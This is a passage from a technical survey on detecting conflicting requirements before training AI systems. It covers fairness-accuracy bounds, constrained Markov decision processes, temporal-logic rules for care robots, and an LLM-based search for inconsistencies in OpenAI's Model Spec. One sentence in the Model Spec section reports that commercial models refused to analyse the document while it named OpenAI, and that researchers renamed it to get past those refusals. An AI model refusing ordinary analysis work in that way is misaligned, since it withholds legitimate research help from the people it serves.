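In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate the best attainable trade-off between fairness and accuracy from even less information. They use each person's group and soft label, which is the probability that the person has the outcome.

If three people have soft labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the best yes-or-no guesses are wrong with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Even without a fairness constraint, no classifier can have an expected error rate below the average of these, about 23%.

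For statistical parity, the best rule moves the two groups' thresholds away from 0.5 in opposite directions. If the groups are equally large, the thresholds might be 0.6 and 0.4. The method searches for the shift that reduces the gap to the required level, then estimates the error rate at that shift. If the lowest possible error rate at a gap of 2 points is 20%, a specification that allows only 15% is unsatisfiable.

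Sharma and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, images and the Adult dataset. At a given level of unfairness, their estimated error rate was lower than that of every competing method except one, which calculates a different lower bound that may be unattainable.

The guarantees assume exact soft labels. On Adult, the labels came from a logistic regression model, so the estimate was only as reliable as that model. The method handles statistical parity and equal TPRs only one at a time, so it can detect a conflict between either criterion and a required level of accuracy, but not between several fairness criteria.

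### Errors in the base rates

All these checks depend on estimates. For the base rates in Chouldechova's data, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups is

1.96 · √(0.51 · 0.49/3,696 + 0.39 · 0.61/2,454) = 0.025.

The gap is therefore 12 points, give or take about 2.5. With 100 people in each group, the same gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points, too wide to tell which group had the higher base rate.

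A designer can account for sampling error by repeating the check across the plausible range of base-rate gaps. In the example with a PPV of 60% and a TPR of 50%, the FPRs have to differ by about 13 points. If the true base-rate gap is 9.5 points, they have to differ by about 11, and if it is 14.5 points, by about 16. A tolerance of 5 points is too small in every case, so sampling error doesn't cast doubt on this conclusion, though it would with 100 people per group. Jiang and Dobriban add that small samples can also make feasible constraints look infeasible.

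More data won't help if the data measure the wrong outcome. Chouldechova's base rates count people whom the police rearrested, but the court cares about who reoffended. In the FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 60% of each group reoffended, but the police caught 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, as in Broward County, although the true rates were equal. The check would then show a conflict that exists for rearrest but not for reoffending. Unequal policing could also hide a real difference.

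Base rates can also change after the check. Suppose both groups start with a base rate of 40%, and the tool has a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 25% in each. Its PPV is then 63% in both groups. If one group's base rate rises to 46% and the error rates stay the same, the PPV for that group rises to 69%, and the tool violates a 5-point tolerance that it used to meet. The designer should repeat the check on new data after deployment.

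### When the check itself is hard

The linear programs in this section can be solved quickly, but some closely related questions are much harder. Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether, when groups have equal base rates, any score more informative than the base rate meets their three conditions. This question is NP-complete if people with identical records must all get the same score. A proposed score can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm can quickly find a score that meets the conditions, or show that none exists, in every case.

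The proof starts from a known hard problem called Subset Sum, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target. A list of 50 numbers has about a quadrillion combinations.

To turn this into a question about fairness, Kleinberg and colleagues use the fact that giving two kinds of record the same score lowers the average score of positives. Suppose two equally common kinds of record have reoffending rates of 40% and 60%. The positives, who are the people who reoffend, average 0.52 if each kind is scored at its own rate, but 0.5 if everyone gets 0.5. In the proof, group 2 has a pair of similar records for each number on the list, and merging a pair lowers the positives' average in proportion to that number. Group 1 has only one informative score, which fixes the average that group 2 has to match. The averages match only if the numbers for the merged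 pairs add up to the target.

The result concerns the worst case, so a solver may still work on many real datasets. The proof also doesn't apply if the tool may randomly give different scores to people with identical records. Two informative calibrated scores that favour different groups are then enough. If the first score averages 3 points higher for positives in group 1 than for positives in group 2, and the second averages 1 point lower, using the first for a random quarter of people and the second for the rest removes the gap. Kleinberg and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm can always determine if two such scores exist.

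## How can constraints on a sequence of actions be checked before training?

The checks in the previous section treat each decision separately. An agent that acts repeatedly influences which situations it faces next, so its constraints can conflict in ways the designer can't detect from base rates. If the designer knows how each action changes the situation, they can use a linear program to check before training whether any policy meets all the constraints.

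The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each constraint sets a threshold θᵢ for a reward rᵢ, as in Szepesvári's world of two states. A feasibility check only has to determine whether some policy reaches every threshold, so it can ignore the main reward.

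### The program over occupancy measures

Searching through policies directly is awkward, because a small change in what the agent does today affects everything it does later. It is easier to search through occupancy measures. Let x(s, a) be the share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The designer then asks a solver for numbers that meet these conditions:

- Every x(s, a) is at least 0, and together they add up to 1.
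- For every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′), where the second sum covers all states s′ and actions a′.
- For every constraint i, Σ x(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) ≥ θᵢ.

The middle condition is the flow equation. Its left side is the share of time the agent spends in s, and its right side is how often the agent arrives there, counting a step that stays in s as an arrival. In the long run these have to match.

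All the conditions are linear. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. If the solver finds a solution, the designer can turn it into a policy by dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of choosing a in s. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that any action will do in a state whose total is zero, because the agent never reaches it. If there is no solution, no policy satisfies the constraints, even one that remembers its entire history, because the frequencies of every policy obey the flow equations.

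When later steps count for less, the flow equation also includes the starting state. In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025), the right side becomes (1 − γ) · d(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′), where d(s) is the probability of starting in s and γ is the discount factor.

### Three requirements that conflict only together

Suppose a service agent works in two districts, N and S. Each day it either serves the district it is in or spends the day moving to the other one. The designer has three requirements:

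- The agent serves N on at least 45% of days.
- It serves S on at least 45% of days.
- It moves from N to S on at least 10% of days, and from S to N on at least 10%, perhaps because it carries supplies both ways.

Any two of these are compatible:

| Requirements kept | Serving N | Serving S | Moving N to S | Moving S to N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving N, serving S | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Serving N, moving | 45% | 35% | 10% | 10% |
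| Serving S, moving | 35% | 45% | 10% | 10% |

All three together need at least 45 + 45 + 10 + 10 = 110% of the days, but the four shares total 100% because they cover every day exactly once. The infeasibility certificate gives each of the four thresholds a weight of 1, which produces the 110% sum.

If the designer drops the requirement to move from S to N, the remaining thresholds add up to exactly 100%, but they still conflict because of the flow equations. The flow equation for N requires the agent to arrive from S as often as it leaves for S, so moving from N to S on 10% of days means moving back on another 10%. The certificate now gives the remaining movement threshold a weight of 2.

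Testing the three requirements in pairs would have revealed no problem. Ten constraints can also conflict even if all 45 pairs pass. Testing larger groups would eventually find the conflict, but the groups may have to be very large. By Helly's theorem, if the possible occupancy measures form a d-dimensional shape, a minimal conflicting set has at most d + 1 constraints. In the two districts d is 2, so no minimal conflict involves more than three constraints. With 100 states and 5 actions, d can be 400, which raises the limit to 401. The linear program tests all the constraints at once, so it doesn't need to search through groups.

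A solution to the program doesn't guarantee that an agent following it will meet the constraints. Suppose the designer only wants the agent to serve each district on 50% of days. Shares of 50%, 50%, 0% and 0% satisfy the flow equations, so the program accepts this. But those shares mean the agent never moves, so if it starts in N, it never serves S. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) rules out such cases by assuming that the environment is unichain, which means that no policy can split it into separate regions where the agent gets stuck. The error is tiny here, because an agent that moves with probability 1 in 1,000 each day serves each district on 49.95% of days.

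### The least relaxation

The same program can measure how far the requirements are from compatible. The designer lowers all four thresholds by the same amount u and finds the smallest u that leaves a solution. The thresholds then add up to 110% − 4u, which can't exceed 100%, so u must be at least 2.5 points. At that value, the agent can serve each district on 42.5% of days and move in each direction on 7.5%. It does this by moving with probability 15% each day, whichever district it is in.

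*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) uses the corresponding quantity for constraints that can be met. This feasibility margin is the largest amount by which a single policy can clear every threshold at once. In the example, it is −2.5 points.

Lowering every threshold by 2.5 points is the least change under one measure. Cutting them all by the same proportion instead gives about 40.9% for service and 9.1% for movement. The designer could also keep both service requirements and halve the movement requirement to 5% each way, or lower only the service requirement in S, to 35%, which would make the residents of S bear the whole reduction.

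### Which fairness criteria stay linear

To include fairness criteria, the designer makes a person's group and true outcome part of the state. The shares of true positives, false positives and so on are then sums of the unknowns. Whether a criterion is linear depends on what the policy can change:

| Criterion | Base rates fixed | Base rates depend on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Linear | Linear |
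| Equal TPRs or equal FPRs | Linear | Products of unknowns |
| Equal PPVs | Products of unknowns | Products of unknowns |
| A TPR, FPR or PPV at a stated value | Linear | Linear |

The table is for policies that don't change how many people from each group the agent deals with. If a policy does change those numbers, statistical parity also leads to products of unknowns, because the share of each group that is flagged is then one unknown divided by another.

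The last row means that Jiang and Dobriban's method of avoiding the products, which checks one narrow band of PPVs at a time, also works here. If the tolerance is 5 points and the values checked are 1 point apart, bands that extend 3 points either side of each value cover every permitted pair. If every band is infeasible, so is the original constraint.

The agent also can't see the true outcome, so without a further constraint the solver may again return perfect prediction. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) therefore requires the agent to treat people with the same record alike, whatever their outcome. This condition sets two ratios of unknowns equal, so the program is no longer linear. A designer can first solve the program without it. If even an agent that sees the outcomes can't meet the remaining constraints, no real agent can. Finding a solution, however,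 doesn't show that a real agent could meet them all.

As in Penn and Patty's model, a policy that changes base rates can make a conflict disappear. Suppose a lender's clients are either on track or behind. Each month, 20% of those on track fall behind, while 50% of those behind recover if the agent offers them a payment plan and 10% recover if it doesn't. In the long run, 29% of clients are behind if the agent offers everyone a plan and 67% if it offers no one a plan. If an earlier lender offered plans to only one of two groups, today's base rates would be 29% and 67%, and a check based on them would find a severe conflict between predictive parity and error-rate balance. But an agent that offers everyone a plan eventually brings both groups to 29%. The linear program accounts for this change because it solves for the share of clients who are behind.

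The designer also has to decide when the criteria apply. The stepwise paper enforces them at every step. At the first step the agent hasn't changed anything yet, so today's base rates still produce the conflict. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) compares the groups' expected totals over the whole sequence. This requirement is easier to satisfy, but if later years count as much as earlier ones, it allows a lender to give one group all its loans this year and the other group all of its next year.

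### If the policy may not use chance

Ordinary decision processes always have a deterministic optimal policy, as *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) notes. With constraints, the agent may have to randomise, as in Szepesvári's example. Under mild conditions, though, a problem with m constraints has an optimal policy that is a mixture of at most m + 1 deterministic ones, as *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* (González-Hernández and Villarreal, 2009) shows.

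An agent can sometimes meet its constraints by using memory instead of randomising. Suppose the designer of the service agent lowers the movement requirement to 5% each way. An agent that looks only at its current district and never randomises will either eventually stop moving or move every day, so it cannot meet the requirements. An agent that counts days can serve for nine days, move on the tenth and repeat, which meets every requirement exactly.

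In other cases, the constraints can be satisfied only by choosing at random. Suppose a dispatcher has to assign jobs of 3, 5 and 6 hours to two vans, and neither van's expected load may exceed 7 hours. Tossing a coin for each job gives both vans an expected load of 7 hours. A fixed assignment would have to split the jobs into two sets of exactly 7 hours, which is impossible. For the same reason, even with the coin tosses, one van gets at least 8 hours of work every day. If the designer meant the 7-hour limit to hold each day, the constraint on expected load is the wrong one, and solving the linear program will not show the mistake.

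With many jobs, finding a fixed assignment is the same kind of problem as Subset Sum, which made the fairness check with equal base rates hard. McMahan (2024) reports in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that with two or more constraints, even finding one feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. A single constraint on expected cost is easy to check: the designer works backwards from the last step to find the policy with the lowest expected cost, then compares that cost with the budget.

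The same backward calculation works for two stricter kinds of constraint that McMahan covers. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within the budget on every possible run. An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every moment of every run. Suppose a car has 10 litres of fuel. A route that uses 4 or 14 litres with equal probability uses 9 on average, so it meets the constraint on expected cost but not the almost-sure one. A route that uses 12 litres before the car can take on another 5 has a net cost of 7, so it meets the almost-sure constraint but not the anytime one, because the car runs out of fuel on the way.

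### Constraints that must hold at every step

Some constraints, such as never hitting a wall, must hold at every step, not just on average. For these, the designer has to find the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. Yang and colleagues call a state initially feasible if some policy satisfies the designer's constraints at the current step, and endlessly feasible if such a policy will always exist from then on.

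Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall on a grid. Each second it can raise or lower its speed by 1 or keep it the same, and then it moves a number of squares equal to its new speed. It starts 5 squares from the wall at speed 4. If it brakes as hard as possible, it moves 3 squares, then 2, reaching the wall at speed 2. In the next second it has to move at least 1 more square, so it crashes. The crash was certain from the start, even though the robot did not hit the wall in the first two seconds.

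A designer can find all such states by elimination:

1. List every state in which the robot has not hit the wall.
2. Remove each state from which every action leads to a crash or to a state already removed.
3. Repeat until a pass removes nothing.

The elimination removes the state in the example on the third pass. A state survives if a robot at speed v is at least v(v − 1)/2 squares from the wall, which is 6 squares at speed 4. If the starting state is eliminated, no training method can satisfy the constraint. If it survives, the designer can replace "don't hit the wall" with this distance rule, which is easier to enforce because the agent only has to look one step ahead. Yang and colleagues call a function that expresses such a rule a feasibility function, and show that using one makes every initially feasible state endlessly feasible.

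Chance makes absolute constraints much harder to meet. If the brakes can fail in any second, however rarely, a moving robot might hit the wall from any distance. The elimination then removes every state in which the robot is moving. The designer would have to accept some small probability of a crash.

Similarly, Szepesvári's randomising agent met both constraints on average over starting states, but no policy could meet them separately for each starting state.

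### When there is only a simulator

The linear program needs a list of states and their transition probabilities. A robot that sees through a camera has too many states to list, but its designer may have a simulator. ApproPO, an algorithm by Miryoosefi and colleagues, needs only a simulator and an ordinary reinforcement learning method to search for a policy that meets the constraints. It trains policies, unlike the earlier checks, but it can report a conflict before producing a final one.

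The designer first chooses what to measure. In the two districts, this could be the shortfall on each of the four thresholds, with a negative number for a surplus. Each round of the algorithm then has four steps:

1. Take the current weights λ, one for each shortfall, and define a single reward that is minus the weighted sum of the shortfalls.
2. Train a policy on this reward until it earns at least 0, or as close to 0 as the method can guarantee.
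3. Run the policy in the simulator to estimate its shortfalls.
4. If the estimated reward is clearly below 0, stop and return "problem is infeasible." Otherwise, raise the weights on the requirements that the policy missed, lower them on those it exceeded, and start the next round.

After T rounds without such a report, the algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it has trained, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each episode.

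The report of infeasibility is valid because a policy that met every requirement would have no positive shortfalls, so its reward would be at least 0 for any nonnegative weights. If training can't reach 0, no such policy exists, and the weights are the certificate of infeasibility. With equal weights, every policy earns the same negative reward, because the shortfalls in the two districts always add up to 10 points.

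"Clearly below 0" depends on two error terms. Let ε₀ be how far the trained policy may fall short of the reward it should reach, and ε₁ the largest error in the estimated measurements. The algorithm reports infeasibility only if the reward is below −(ε₀ + ε₁). If it returns a mixture instead, the distance between the mixture's measurements and the target is at most

(B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁,

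where B is the largest possible size of the measurements at one step. More rounds shrink the first term, but the other two remain.

For the two districts, with everything measured as a share of days, B/(1 − γ) is about 1.11. Any policy misses the target by at least 0.05, the distance when the 10 points of shortfall are spread evenly. If ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.01, the bound falls below 0.05 after about 3,100 rounds, so the algorithm must report the conflict by then and may do so much sooner. If both errors were 0.02, the bound would never fall below 0.06, and the algorithm could return a mixture without reporting the conflict. A returned policy therefore shows only that the constraints can nearly be met.

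The larger problem is that nobody knows ε₀ for a neural network. In practice, Miryoosefi and colleagues stop when training has run for too long without reaching a reward of 0, and call the problem "empirically infeasible." But training could just as well have got stuck. In their experiment, a simulated Mars rover has to reach a goal with at most a 20% chance of hitting a rock. The algorithm met these constraints after about 8,000 steps in the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how often training gets stuck. A test on constraints known to conflict, and on hard ones known to be compatible, would be more informative.

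The mixture also satisfies the constraints only on average over episodes. An agent that serves only N in half of its episodes and only S in the other half serves each district on 50% of days. If an episode lasts a year, one district gets no service that year.

### How much data a verdict takes

Most research on learning in unknown environments doesn't test feasibility. Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* that every existing method for constrained bandits assumed the constraints could be met. The assumption is still common for CMDPs. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) assumes that some policy meets the threshold with room to spare, and calls this condition mild and widely adopted. The condition may be mild for one constraint, but a designer with a long list of norms can't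 be sure it holds.

Gangrade and colleagues built a test for the simpler case where actions don't affect later situations and scores are a linear function of the action. The test runs actions, records their noisy scores and stops once the scores show whether the feasibility margin is positive or negative. The number of trials grows with 1/margin², so a conflict of 0.5 points would take about 25 times as many trials to detect as one of 2.5 points.

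The margin has a similar effect in CMDPs. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives a method that estimates the transition probabilities by sampling every action in every state, then solves the estimated problem. If small violations are acceptable, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the margin. If the policy must meet every constraint exactly, the number grows with 1/margin², so a margin of 1 point needs 100 times as many samples as a margin of 10 points. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds the same pattern for an agent that learns by acting instead of sampling states at will. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for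 a positive margin, but its algorithm limits the total violation during learning and doesn't show whether a solution exists.

*Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Li and Cheung, 2026) comes closest to a direct test for agents. It gives an algorithm that either finds a policy whose expected reward reaches a threshold or returns "None," and is wrong with probability at most δ. The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, based on the most favourable transition probabilities that the data still allow. It returns "None" once even this estimate is below the threshold and confidence is high enough.

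Proving that no policy works takes many more trials than confirming that one does. To confirm a candidate, the algorithm can run it repeatedly, and the number of extra runs needed for more confidence doesn't depend on how many states and actions there are. To return "None," it has to explore every action in every state, in case one of them leads to a higher reward. If the best achievable reward exactly equals the threshold, the expected number of trials is infinite. Li and Cheung's experiments used only four-state environments where a good policy existed, so they didn't test how the algorithm performs when the correct answer is "None."

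Li and Cheung's algorithm handles one threshold, and checking several constraints one at a time would miss conflicts between them. In the two districts, the agent could serve N on 100% of days, which is 55 percentage points more than required, and it could also easily meet each of the other requirements on its own. A designer who suspects a conflict can first combine the constraints into a weighted sum, using weights that ApproPO could supply. With a weight of 1 on each constraint, the agent earns exactly 1 a day whatever it does, but the combined threshold is 1.1. The algorithm would eventually return "None," which would prove the conflict at the chosen confidence level.

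A designer may also want to check a single policy rather than the whole specification. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) presents an algorithm that does this before every episode. The algorithm searches for policies using optimistic estimates but runs a candidate only if a pessimistic estimate of its constraint value reaches the threshold. If no candidate passes, either the constraint is impossible to meet or the agent doesn't have enough data yet.

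### Tasks that no reward expresses

A designer can also fail earlier, when turning a wish into a reward. Suppose a manager wants the service agent to settle in one district and doesn't care which. The agent may start in either, and two policies are acceptable: serve in N and leave S, or serve in S and leave N. A reward that makes the first policy optimal must make serving a best action in N and moving a best action in S, and one that makes the second optimal must do the reverse. If both policies are optimal, serving and moving are therefore equally good in both districts, so an agent that moves every day and never serves anyone is optimal too.

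This is a version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They study rewards that depend only on the current state and action, not on the history, and they show that some tasks have no such reward. They also give an efficient way to find out. For a set of acceptable policies, it works like this:

1. Calculate how often each acceptable policy visits each state.
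2. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Use a linear program to look for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same value and every policy from step 2 a lower one.
4. Return the reward if there is one, and otherwise report that none exists.

Abel and colleagues tried this method on random tasks in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The method requires a complete model of the environment. Even if a suitable reward exists for each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

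A constraint can fail this test and still be satisfiable. An engineer could program either of the manager's two policies by hand. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several reward functions together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal chances of starting in either district, the manager could require the agent to spend at least 5% of its discounted time moving and at least 90% serving. An agent that always serves fails the first requirement, one that always moves fails the second, and both acceptable policies pass. A random policy that moves on 5% of days would also pass without ever settling down, so the manager would also have to rule out random policies.

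## How can conflicts be found in written rules?

The checks in the last two sections need numerical norms, such as a limit on false positive rates or a minimum share of days. Designers also write norms as sentences, such as "open the curtains when the user asks." If the sentences follow a strict pattern, a program can translate them into logic and a solver can look for conflicts. Rules for chatbots are mostly ordinary prose, full of exceptions and examples, and researchers have begun using language models to look for conflicts in them.

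### Rules precise enough for a solver

SLEEC rules set social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural limits on what a machine may do. Lawyers, ethicists, psychologists and engineers write them for systems such as care robots, in a restricted language close to English. Each rule names an event, a response and usually a time limit, and may add exceptions beginning with "unless."

The main example of Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, is a robot that helps people dress. Suppose it has two rules about curtains:

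- When the user asks for the curtains to be opened and is not underdressed, open them within 30 minutes.
- When the user asks for the curtains to be opened, do not open them within 40 minutes.

The translation turns each rule into a statement about times. The first rule requires that every request at a time t when the user is dressed have an opening at some time t′ with t ≤ t′ ≤ t + 30. The second prohibits, for every request at time t, an opening at any t′ with t ≤ t′ ≤ t + 40.

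If the solver only had to find a history that obeys both rules, it would succeed immediately, because the robot obeys both on a day when nobody asks. This is like the tool that met a court's fairness constraints by flagging nobody, and the remedy is similar. For each rule, Feng and colleagues require its trigger to occur at least once, then run the solver again. Once a dressed user asks, the first rule requires an opening during a period when the second forbids one, so there is no solution.

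They call this a vacuous conflict, meaning nobody can trigger the rule without the robot breaking a rule. Only the first rule has this problem. An underdressed user can trigger the second, and the robot can obey it by leaving the curtains closed. When there is no solution, the solver also returns a proof, which plays the same role as an infeasibility certificate. The software traces the proof back to the clauses that caused the contradiction and highlights them for the people who wrote the rules.

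The same method can test whether the rules allow what the robot is supposed to do. Suppose it must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The two rules are compatible, but together they make the robot leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the designers want it to stay for at least 30 minutes after the fall, the rules are too restrictive.

### Conflicts that arise only in some situations

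Here is another pair of rules from the same paper. The first is odd, but it makes a simple illustration:

- When the user asks for the curtains to be opened and is not underdressed, do not open them within 30 minutes.
- When someone calls support, open the curtains within 40 minutes.

Suppose someone calls support at minute 1, so the robot has to open the curtains by minute 41. At minute 11 they are still closed, and the user asks the robot to open them. The rules then ban the robot from opening them until after minute 41, so it will break one of the rules whatever it does. If the user had asked at minute 5 instead, the ban would have ended at minute 35, leaving enough time to open them.

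Each rule can apply without causing trouble, so neither has a vacuous conflict. The robot has broken no rule so far, but every possible continuation breaks one. Feng and colleagues call this a situational conflict. Searching for such a situation directly is hard, because the solver has to find one history and then rule out all its continuations. The researchers instead look for a moment when a rule takes effect but the rules already in force make it impossible to obey. Every conflict this shortcut finds is genuine, but it misses what they call transitive conflicts, in which nothing blocks the required response when its rule takes effect.

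*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example. A care robot must call the emergency services when a smoke alarm goes off, but it must not call them for a person on the floor who hasn't consented. The two rules conflict only if the alarm goes off while such a person is on the floor. The designers could fix this by adding an exception to the consent rule, but they would first have to think of the situation.

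### What the solver found in nine projects

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 233 rules from nine projects, including a tree-disease drone, a hospital triage system and a self-driving car that makes way for ambulances. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand. The solver then took less than a minute per project on a laptop.

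It found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the writers had already removed them. But it found 20 situational conflicts they had missed, 8 of them in a system for keeping drivers attentive. Each involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions the system could measure, which explains why the writers overlooked them.

The solver also found 8 redundant rules, 2 purposes that the rules made impossible, and 38 gaps where a machine could obey every rule and still do something the writers considered harmful. Another 6 reported gaps were false alarms, but none of the conflicts were. These categories add up to 68 issues, although the paper's abstract gives 62 and the 2025 paper gives 40.

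The writers co-authored the study, so this is not an independent test, but they did not help build the tool. When they fixed the issues, 60% of their changes added rules and only 10% deleted them. A longer rulebook has more opportunities for conflict, so designers should run the check again after every repair.

The 2025 version of the tool gives shorter explanations, showing only the conditions relevant to a conflict. In a trial with four people, the average time to understand and resolve a conflict fell by about 43%. This is weak evidence because the trial was so small, and some of the reduction came from a new auto-completion feature. Kolyakov and colleagues have not yet made the tool suggest repairs.

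When the solver finds no conflict, that result covers only the translated rules. The solver treats "underdressed" as either true or false, but whether the word includes a patient in a dressing gown depends on the robot's sensors and programmers. If the robot applies the word differently than the lawyer would, the solver has checked a different rule from the one the lawyer meant.

### Rules that an agent can't guarantee

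Rules can be consistent on paper and still be impossible for an agent to obey, because other people also decide what happens. Computer scientists call a specification realizable if the agent has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does. This is a stronger requirement than satisfiability:

- Satisfiable: some behaviour by the environment and some behaviour by the agent together obey the rules.
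- Realizable: some strategy for the agent obeys the rules against every behaviour by the environment, using only what has happened so far.

If people other than the robot call support, the robot can avoid the earlier conflict between the rules about support and curtains by opening the curtains as soon as somebody calls. But if the user asks for open curtains at the moment of the call, minute 1, the robot must wait until after minute 31. If the user asks again at minute 21, the robot must wait until after minute 51, which is past the deadline of minute 41. No strategy lets the robot follow the rules when a user does this, so the rules are satisfiable but not realizable.

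The designer could add an assumption that the user asks at most once an hour. The robot can then always succeed by opening the curtains at the first moment after the call when no ban applies. A ban lasts 30 minutes and another can't begin for 30 minutes after it ends, so such a moment always comes before the deadline. The guarantee fails if a user asks more often.

An agent may also fail because it can't see the future. Temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, makes such cases easy to write down. Let G mean "at every step" and X mean "at the next step." The rule

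G(unlock ↔ X visitor)

requires a robot to unlock a door at a step exactly when a visitor arrives at the next one. For every sequence of visits, there is a correct sequence of unlockings, and anyone could write it down afterwards. But the robot has to choose first. If it unlocks the door, the visitor may stay away, and if it doesn't, the visitor may come.

Feng and colleagues' definition of a situational conflict does not cover this case. Under that definition, a conflict arises when a lawful history has no lawful continuation, and a continuation includes what people do as well as what the robot does. Here a lawful continuation always exists, because the visitor might happen to behave conveniently. The definition can also count a conflict that the robot could have avoided, as it does when the robot waits ten minutes after a call for support. Checking for situational conflicts therefore cannot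 replace checking realizability.

With finitely many states, a designer can check rules about what must never happen by elimination, as with the robot and the wall. But the designer must now remove a state if, whatever the robot does, people could respond in a way that breaks a rule or leads to a state already removed. For temporal logic in general, the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, so the check may be impractical for a long rulebook.

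### Searching ordinary prose

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long document written in English. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour, where "formal" means official rather than written in logic. Translating it into logic would lose the distinctions between "must," "should" and "may," as well as exceptions that depend on judgment. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the text in English and uses a language model in place of the solver, in a method called VeriSpec.

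The Model Spec gives each section one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. If principles from different levels conflict, the higher level wins, so VeriSpec looks only for conflicts within a level. It works in three stages:

1. Extraction. An AI agent turns each principle into a rule with a condition for when it applies and a statement of what the model must then do. It also attaches relevant examples and exceptions from elsewhere in the document. This produced 405 rules.
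2. Clustering. Comparing every pair of rules would take more than 80,000 comparisons, most of them between unrelated rules. VeriSpec instead groups rules from the same level by topic, which gave 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.
3. Verification. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 examines each group five times. To report a conflict, it has to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply and why no response could obey both, and show that nothing in the attached context settles the matter.

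Buyl and colleagues compared pairs of responses. The last stage sets a higher standard, because VeriSpec has to argue that no third response would work either.

Commercial models often refused to analyse the document in depth while it named OpenAI and its models, so Xie and colleagues replaced those names with invented ones.

### Five conflicts and eight false alarms

VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts. Two reviewers examined each one and accepted five:

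| Request or situation | One rule | The other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add comments to code that contains a syntax error, and return only the code | Don't change what the user didn't ask to change | Code should run |
| A local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to say so | Obey applicable law | Tell the user about legal omissions |
| Write a fictional monologue in favour of slavery | Say clearly that human rights violations are wrong | Don't impose a view on creative work |
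| Translate "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for another program to read | Follow the instruction without comment | Point out false premises |
| "Tell me I'm not a bad mom," from someone who has endangered their child | The model may be polite to avoid worsening worries about self-image | Don't flatter the user |

OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions about all five examples, but some are more convincing than others. The politeness rule only permits the model to be reassuring, so a model that declines to flatter the parent breaks neither rule. Under VeriSpec's definition, two rules conflict only if no response obeys both, so these don't, although they may still confuse a model that has to learn from both passages. The slavery example depends on treating a request for fiction as a question about human rights. The code example is much stronger, because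 the model has to either leave the error or fix it, and the user has ruled out an explanation.

Xie and colleagues also tested simpler methods using the same language model, again with five attempts each:

| Method | Reported | Accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with the whole document | 9 | 0 | $28 |
| One prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 | $5 |
| Verification of each section's text | 10 | 1 | $59 |
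| Verification of extracted rules, by section | 8 | 1 | $64 |
| Same groups as VeriSpec, without its standard of evidence | 221 | 3 | $47 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $56 |

When the model received the whole document, it tended to notice a tension between two passages and overlook a nearby exception that resolved it. When it went section by section, it found only the conflict about legal omissions, whose two rules are in the same section. The standard of evidence reduced false alarms the most. Without it, reviewers had to read about 74 reports for every conflict they accepted, compared with fewer than 3 for VeriSpec. The costs in the table don't include the reviewers' time.

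### How much the search may have missed

Nobody knows how many conflicts the Model Spec contains, so these results don't show what fraction VeriSpec found. Xie and colleagues say the number of candidates levelled off at the fifth attempt, but they didn't make a sixth to confirm it.

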